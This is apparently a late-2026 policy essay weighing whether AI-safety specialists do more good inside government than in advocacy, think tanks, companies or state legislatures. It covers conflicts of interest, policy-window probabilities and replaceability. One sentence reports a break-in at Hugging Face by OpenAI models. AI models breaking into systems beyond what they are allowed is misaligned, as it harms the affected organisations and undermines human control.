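Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered both in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the fellowship independently of Open Philanthropy, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that it refused money from donors who wanted to influence particular policies. Fellows and their hosts decided what to work on, including auditing AI tools for equity. He added that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies.

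Horizon's rules should stop a donor from giving fellows instructions, but a donor can influence policy without them. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for their views, yet people who worry about catastrophic risks may be more likely to apply. If a senator's office can have a free specialist in AI and biological weapons but would have to pay for one in AI and hiring discrimination, it will probably do more on biological weapons, even if the fellow never argues for it. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. Researchers could do so by using a lottery to assign fellows among the offices that want one, then recording which AI risks each office works on.

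### Who would be left?

A government could avoid many of these conflicts by refusing to hire anyone with ties to an AI company, but it would lose most of the people who know how companies currently build and test frontier models. This rule would have excluded several of UK AISI's early leaders and Collin Burns, whose past at Anthropic reportedly contributed to his removal from the US testing centre.

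The cheap-talk model implies that a little bias can be worth accepting in return for much better knowledge. But a government can test what candidates know more easily than it can measure their bias.

Past and present ties also deserve different treatment. A former employee who has sold their shares may keep some of the company's outlook, but that influence should fade. A manager on leave still has shares and a job waiting at the company, so the conflict lasts for the whole placement. Governments have a much stronger case for excluding the manager from decisions about frontier AI.

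### What each safeguard misses

The cheapest safeguard is to disclose conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts for people who audit AI companies, and government testers could have one too. A register would let outsiders see that the person who cleared a model used to work for its developer, but it works only if someone acts on it. Between 2001 and 2010, more than 400 former SEC staff filed almost 2,000 forms disclosing plans to represent someone before the agency, according to the Project On Government Oversight. A register also can't include job offers that officials haven't yet received.

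An official who is recused from decisions about a former employer can still apply that company's habits to other companies. If engineers at OpenAI considered a test pointless, a former colleague in government might skip it for Google's models too. Recusal can also end too soon. In their first year, SEC reviewers had a 3% chance of being assigned a company that their old firm had audited. In their second year the chance was 25%, although the bias lasted for several years.

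Divestment, such as Ian Hogarth's sale of his stake in Anthropic, removes the chance to profit from a rising share price. It doesn't remove the influence of friendships, beliefs or the hope of another job. The SEC reviewers missed errors even though they had no financial stake in the result, according to the McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*. The cost of divestment also deters some recruits.

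Waiting periods can apply before an official handles a former employer's work or after the official leaves government. Long waits are awkward in AI. Under a five-year limit, like the American Accounting Association's on reviewing work from a former institution, someone who left an AI company when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would still be waiting. A two-year wait after leaving government would affect many people. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that, of 495 former officials who now help lead large US companies, more than a third had moved within two years.

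Officials can also avoid a waiting period if it depends on their pay. The US restriction that Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied applied to officials with basic salaries of at least $172,400 in 2021. In 33 agencies they found unusual numbers of staff just below the threshold, and estimate that about half the regulators there gave up some pay to stay under it. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found the same behaviour among congressional staff. A rule based on duties, such as advising on whether to delay a model's release, would be harder to avoid. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that doubling the US waiting period to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%.

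Funding from several donors makes it harder for any one of them to threaten a programme, but it doesn't help if they all want the same thing. UK AISI's Alignment Project supports research on making AI behave as intended. Its backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and charities, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The companies compete with each other, but they might all prefer lighter regulation.

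A long list of funders can also hide who is paying. US tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 grant-makers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, gave 39%. Another 47% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage charitable accounts for other people, so the filings don't show whose money it was.

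In the SEC accounting study, review teams did worse when they included someone with ties to the auditor, so adding independent colleagues may not be enough. A testing institute could instead give each company's models to a team in which nobody has worked for that company in the past five years, and have former employees brief the team before it starts. UK AISI probably has enough technical staff to do this for most tests, but the much smaller US centre would find it harder. Both could also record who tested each model, then check whether teams with company ties missed more of the dangerous abilities discovered later.

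## Is working inside government a better way to influence AI than the alternatives?

An AI specialist with no conflicts of interest could work for a government, but could also campaign in public, lobby legislators, do research at a think tank or work on safety at an AI company. Government is probably the best choice for people who can soon start a job that would otherwise stay empty or go to someone much less able. For everyone else, the choice is less clear than supporters of government work suggest, because officials change little unless people outside government have prepared proposals and built support for them.

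### What supporters of government work expect

Much of the advice to join government is about timing. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, tells readers to build expertise and contacts before an issue becomes urgent. Its *The US AI policy landscape* gives examples of how fast governments can move. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his 1906 novel about the meatpacking industry. When COVID-19 arrived, people who had spent years on biosecurity very quickly became trusted advisers. Someone who started working on biosecurity that spring would probably have been too late to advise on the first decisions.

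Another argument for working inside government is that governments need people who can carry out policies more than they need ideas. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes this work as getting details right, handling disputes between agencies and writing language that holds up. It uses the opioid crisis as a cautionary example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022 as illegal fentanyl spread. The example is as much about how the laws were designed as how they were carried out, but AI rules could easily fail in the same way.

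Some supporters also hope that people who join now will build expertise that stays in government after they leave. US civil servants can provide this continuity because they stay when the president changes and political appointees leave. Yet 80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a junior civil service job as a first step, since it usually takes a long time to reach a senior one. That may be good advice for someone who wants influence soon, but if every talented graduate followed it, the government would have fewer experienced specialists in ten years.

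Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, had a different reason for joining in April 2024. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind and thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argues that most people at AI companies mean well but face constant market pressure to put speed before caution. Governments can help companies coordinate on safer choices, but they need a clear account of the risks to do so. Irving therefore wanted to supply facts that anyone could use, which doesn't require persuading a minister to adopt a particular policy.

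He also expected to make more difference at the institute than on a company's safety team, because so few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. All but one of the people he consulted agreed. He wrote the piece partly to attract recruits, so it presents the institute favorably, but he gave up a leading job in industry to act on his own argument.

Trusted facts can settle less than this argument implies. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, when people can understand the same problem in several ways. Evidence reduces uncertainty but can leave ambiguity unresolved. For example, a test can establish that a model breaks into company networks, but officials still have to decide whether that is a reason to restrict the model or to give it to network defenders first.

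### How policy windows open

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the theory of policy windows in 1984. He argued that attention to a problem, work on possible solutions and the political mood develop largely independently. Major change becomes possible when all three align, and they rarely stay aligned for long. Cairney compares this to a space launch, which controllers abort unless every condition is right. A workable solution can take years or decades to develop, so someone has to have one ready before politicians want it.

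Later researchers have made the theory more precise. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes work by Herweg and colleagues that splits the window in two. In the "agenda window", a problem gets attention and somebody attaches a proposal to it. In the "decision window", the proposal has to get through party politics and past anyone with a veto. Birkland found that a crisis doesn't automatically open a window. Whether it does depends partly on how clear the causes and harms are, and on whether organised groups are ready to act.

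Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 created an opportunity to change AI policy in Washington. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, and that the administration seemed ready to change its hands-off approach to AI. In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were already well advanced on a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. One of its two sources said the work had begun before Mythos.

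Supporters of regulation fared less well when decisions were made. President Trump called off the signing of an AI order on 21 May and signed a revised one on 2 June. The revised order set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to certain models 30 days early, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The same model, Mythos, led to a separate agreement in Brussels, where the European Commission confirmed on 1 June that Anthropic would give it access, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

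Officials already in government that April could work on the details. Most people who applied for jobs because of Mythos could not have started before Trump signed the order. But the officials didn't control the result, which depended on Trump, and he changed his mind at the last moment.

Kingdon's theory is better at explaining such episodes afterwards than at predicting them, and Cairney complains that most scholars apply it superficially. He also argues that people promoting a policy in the US federal system have to wait for the right conditions, while those in smaller systems can sometimes help create them. An expert may therefore have more control over timing in a US state or a small country than in Washington.

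### From a job offer to a better outcome

A specialist who applies for a government job improves an outcome through a policy window only if six things happen:

1. The government hires the specialist.
2. The specialist is in post, and knows how the place works, when a window opens.
3. Decision-makers hear the specialist's advice.
4. They decide something different because of it.
5. Officials carry out the decision.
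6. The outcome is better than the one the government would otherwise have reached.

The second step depends on how often windows open. If they open at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). Suppose a window opens every two years on average, so r is 0.5. A specialist with a two-year post who spends the first six months learning the job has 1.5 useful years, and a 53% chance that a window opens in that time. If the specialist loses a full year instead of six months, perhaps because of security vetting, the chance falls to 39%.

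| Situation | Useful time in post | Chance if windows open 0.5 times a year | Chance if they open twice a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year post, six months lost | 1.5 years | 53% | 95% |
| Two-year post, one year lost | 1 year | 39% | 86% |
| One year until the key decisions, six months lost | 0.5 years | 22% | 63% |
| The same, but the specialist first has to get hired (101 days) | 0.22 years | 11% | 36% |

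Nobody knows how often these windows open. In 2026, Mythos, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models and the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions all brought AI to political leaders' attention, which suggests that agenda windows now open at least twice a year. Governments make binding decisions in far fewer of them. The first column of percentages is probably more accurate for someone who wants a new law, and the second for someone who wants ministers to issue a warning or fund a testing programme.

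### How much time is left?

The bottom half of the table matters because some forecasters expect the most important decisions to come within about a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

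Their main new evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but thinks ruling it out is a clear mistake.

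These forecasts weaken the case for long preparation. 80,000 Hours usually recommends building skills and contacts first, and it suggests shorter degrees and quick routes such as fellowships for people who expect the key decisions within three to five years. It makes an exception for people who are confident that AI as capable as humans is fairly likely by 2027. Lifland and his colleagues now seem to be in that group. A person who shares their view and isn't yet in government should probably look for work that starts next month, since a slow application leaves only an 11% chance of catching a window at the lower rate.

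Someone already working in government has a full useful year and a 39% chance, so the same forecasts give existing officials a reason to stay. Those officials might also gain time, because the forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, and a slowdown would probably need governments to agree to it.

Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback should things take longer. A two-year government post that begins soon does fairly well by that standard, while a six-year doctorate to prepare for one does badly.

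### The whole chain, and who else would have done it

The probabilities below are for an imaginary specialist applying for a two-year post. All except the 53% are guesses, meant to show how quickly the chance of success shrinks.

| Link | Assumed chance | Evidence that the link can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 50% | Good: fellowships bring in people who would otherwise work elsewhere |
| In post in time | 53% | Moderate: windows exist, but their frequency is uncertain |
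| Heard | 50% | Moderate: British ministers cited UK AISI's tests within days, but the US centre's seem to have counted for little in June 2026 |
| Decision changed | 20% | Weak: no AI case separates expert advice from other causes |
| Decision carried out | 60% | Moderate: American thrifts took more risks after losing their supervisors, under the same rules |
| Outcome better | 80%, with a 20% chance that it is worse | Very weak |

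Multiplying the first five factors gives a 1.6% chance that the specialist changes a decision and officials carry it out. If four in five of those changes help and one in five does as much harm as each of the others does good, the net benefit is equivalent to a 0.95% chance of a better outcome.

The calculation does not yet account for replaceability, the extent to which another person would have done the work equally well. If the runner-up for the job would have achieved 70% as much, the specialist adds only the remaining 30%, and the figure falls to about 0.3%, or one in 350. That could still justify two years of work if the decision affects the safety of millions of people, though reasonable changes to the guesses could move the figure tenfold in either direction.

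The example also leaves out the work an official does between windows. The bank examiners sent to Dallas in 1986 didn't need a new law to stop thrifts from taking extra risks. Someone who writes testing guidance or checks a company's claims can be useful even when no window is open. This makes the argument about implementation stronger than the one about windows.

How easily a person can be replaced varies widely between jobs. The US Tech Force had more than 700 vetted candidates by April 2026, so a typical software engineer who turned down an offer would have had a capable substitute. But the European AI Office couldn't fill its post of lead scientific adviser for more than a year. If a suitable person had taken that job early, nearly everything they achieved there would not have happened without them. Taking a job also displaces the runner-up, but the field loses less if that person goes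 on to do good work elsewhere, such as at a think tank.

A good security engineer with no opinion about superintelligence may test a model's safeguards just as well as someone who worries about AI risk, though people who work on AI risk sometimes assume that any official who doesn't share their worries would do a worse job. An official's opinions probably make more difference in jobs that involve choosing which problems to investigate.

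### Campaigning and lobbying

The strongest case for campaigning is that governments already have more good proposals than they are willing to adopt. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI. Companies don't consistently apply known safety practices, and governments don't require them to. On this view, another paper adds little, because officials who don't believe in the problem won't read it.

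The essay estimates that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate and suggests that it should have between one and three advocates per researcher. Industry is not short of advocates. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

The ratio alone doesn't show that the field has too much research, because one good study can be used by a hundred campaigners, and one badly designed demand can waste all their work. But research that is useful only through advocates is worth less when there are few of them. The essay discloses an interest, since CeSIA does this kind of work. It doesn't call for research to stop, and it lists several kinds that would help, including demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and studies of what persuades officials.

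The best evidence that lobbying can work quickly comes from Canada. According to the CeSIA essay, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI approached members of Parliament, assembled a cross-party group that signed a public statement, and prompted a series of hearings on the risks of superintelligence. Hearings are an early step, though, and the essay doesn't report any change in Canadian law.

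Progress in the US Congress is harder to judge. By the essay's count, 40 current members have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay also gives a doubling time of about 5.5 months, which can't be right for the whole period. At that rate, even if the count had started at one in early 2023, it would have passed 150 by mid-2026.

Conversations change minds slowly. The essay cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that advocates need many different messengers to repeat their message. The advice is sensible, but such a small effect is also a reason to doubt how much a campaign can achieve with busy officials in the time available.

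Research by Schiff, summarised by Signé, found that public attention to AI on social media influenced Congress's attention when people discussed the economy but not when they discussed ethics. Campaigners may therefore find it easier to make Congress act on jobs than on the loss of human control. AI has also become important to voters, more than half of whom said in an NBC exit poll from November 2026 that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, Lau and colleagues report.

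Campaigns can also backfire. Leicht warns in *The flood* that money spent too narrowly and visibly provokes opponents, and that heavy spending by industry has already led some candidates to avoid commenting on AI. If AI safety came to look like one party's cause, officials who work on it would have a harder time under the other party.

Access to policymakers doesn't guarantee the outcome a group wants, either. The technology industry had far more meetings in Brussels than its critics, and it has many lobbyists in Washington. Yet in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

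### Research outside government

Think tanks can spend years preparing a proposal without a minister demanding quick results. According to Kingdon's theory, somebody has to do this preparation. Think tanks can also criticise the government openly. But 80,000 Hours describes their influence as "lumpy", meaning occasionally large but mostly unpredictable. It quotes Andrew Selee, a former think tank executive, as saying that if think tanks are judged on whether their policies are implemented, "most would probably fail most of the time".

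The METR report is a recent example of outside research that people noticed. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and within days their findings had changed prominent forecasts. But METR needed Anthropic's permission to study the company, and Anthropic decided what the public could see. Mother Jones reports that critics question whether METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. UK AISI has a similar problem, so working for a government doesn't solve it unless the government has a legal right to the evidence.

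Researchers can sometimes influence policy before officials start worrying about AI. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends looking for policies that reduce AI risks and also serve goals a government already has, as long as the benefit is real. For example, a minister who cares mainly about hospital ransomware might fund tests of how well AI can hack. That would help with cyberattacks, but it's unlikely to lead to rules on dangers the minister doesn't believe in.

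### Working at an AI company

An AI company's staff can influence decisions most directly. They see its models first, can change how they behave, and don't have to wait for a policy window. In 2026 Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview before any government had published a test of it. CSIS concluded from that spring's events that developers, rather than the federal government, were driving the debate on AI and national cybersecurity.

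Employees may also influence governments through their bosses. The head of CeSIA argues that staff can press chief executives, who have extraordinary access to heads of state, to speak more candidly about risk. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence of how often it works.

According to Irving, the main drawback of safety work at an AI company is that it speeds up AI progress overall as well as making the company's models safer. He thought the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases, but he was uneasy relying on that argument and was relieved to do work he was confident was good. A safety researcher also can't make a rival company slow down, even if they can persuade their own managers. This gives people a reason to prefer government if they think competition between companies is the main danger. People who are mainly worried about an unsolved technical problem have a reason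 to stay at the companies that build the models.

### State governments

American states pass far more AI laws than Congress does. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) were enacted. That total doesn't separate laws on frontier models from those on narrower subjects, but two of the largest states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and provides for incident reports and whistleblower protection. New York followed with the RAISE Act.

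80,000 Hours adds that companies often treat a big state's rules as a national standard, and that state governments have fewer technical staff, so one capable recruit can make an unusually large difference. A specialist who can't get a federal job, or can't wait for one, could still work in government by advising a state legislator, and could be much harder to replace there.

States are vulnerable to pressure from Washington. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary,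 with 69.5% of the vote, and plans to bring the bill back.

A state AI law can also be weakened or overridden after it passes. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version that, according to the privacy group EPIC, removed important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress could also override state laws, although the leading House bill may now let stronger ones stand. Fiefia objects even to a temporary block on state laws, saying at a December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

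### Objections to joining government

Some critics think that experts inside government have to moderate their views until they have nothing distinctive left to say. This is partly true. White House staff must advance the president's policies even if they disagree, and officials who want colleagues to listen often choose a milder argument.

But outsiders moderate their views too. The head of CeSIA describes how about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. The groups named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission. UK AISI openly doubted current safety methods in its letter to Andy Burnham, which was much blunter than the groups' submission.

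A gradual change in an official's views is harder to notice than an order to keep quiet. An official may drop one unpopular point to get a meeting and another to keep a colleague's support, and a year later may no longer believe either. Before starting, a recruit could write down the conclusions they expect to defend in private, then reread the list every few months. If their conclusions have changed without new evidence, the job is probably the reason.

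Experts may also legitimise a bad policy. 80,000 Hours lists this among the ways its readers could do harm in government, for instance by implying that someone has the risks under control when nobody does. A voluntary testing scheme run by respected engineers could persuade legislators that they don't need a law. This is most worrying where the experts can neither publish their results nor act on them, as has roughly been the case at the US testing centre since June 2026. It is less of a worry at UK AISI, which still publishes many of its results.

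Staying away wouldn't necessarily prevent the harm, because the scheme might continue with less able staff and the same reassuring name. Staff can tell the public something by resigning, but only once. The risk of harm should still count for more in government than in most other work because, as 80,000 Hours points out, a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report is to correct.

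The most difficult objection is that expertise strengthens the state, which can misuse AI. In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic tried to limit the use of its Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the White House banned Claude from military use entirely, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026). Even testing gives officials power over companies. A Lawfare article argues that officials could favor some companies over others if they help choose who gets early access to new models, especially if they base those choices on a secret National Security Agency benchmark.

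Someone who joins a government with good intentions may still help it misuse AI. An engineer who finds out how a model breaks into networks can't control whether colleagues use that knowledge to protect a hospital or to spy on a journalist. Governments will buy AI with or without that engineer, but a government that wants to misuse it would presumably do so less effectively without good technical staff.

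The objection applies much more to some jobs than to others. 80,000 Hours sees significant potential for harm at the Defense Department and hasn't recommended many jobs there. Congressional staff, auditors and privacy regulators mostly use their expertise to restrain the executive. People who distrust their government have a reason to prefer those jobs, and in some countries a reason not to work for the government at all.

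### When the channels need each other

The six-link example also gives an estimate of how much an official gains from outsiders. If campaigners doubled the rate at which windows open, from one every two years to one a year, the specialist's chance of catching one would rise from 53% to 78%. If a think tank had also prepared a workable proposal, and this raised the chance of changing the decision from 20% to 40%, the specialist would be almost three times as likely to change a policy that officials then carry out, without doing anything differently.

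Campaigners depend in the same way on officials to carry out the laws they campaign for. If a legislature passes a law but a shortage of engineers at the regulator cuts the chance of it being carried out from 60% to 20%, the campaign loses two-thirds of its expected benefit.

Because the chances of success at each link are multiplied together, the same percentage-point increase raises the product most at the link with the lowest chance. Raising a 20% chance to 30% increases the product by half, while raising a 60% chance to 70% increases it by a sixth. The best channel therefore depends on what a particular government lacks, which varies between governments as of December 2026.

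The European Union has an AI law and a regulator, the AI Office, with real powers but too few people to check what companies tell it. An EU citizen who can test frontier models would probably do more good there than at a Brussels think tank, if the office could hire them in time. Britain already employs people who can test the models but has no legal right to see them, so a newcomer there may do more good by persuading members of Parliament to create that right.

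Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their main AI bill is still changing. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that wants to help write AI bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, according to Lau and colleagues. Members will need staff who can read a safety report and draft a clause. For an American specialist who thinks the important decisions will come in 2027, a congressional office that can hire within weeks is probably a better choice than a federal agency that takes months to hire.
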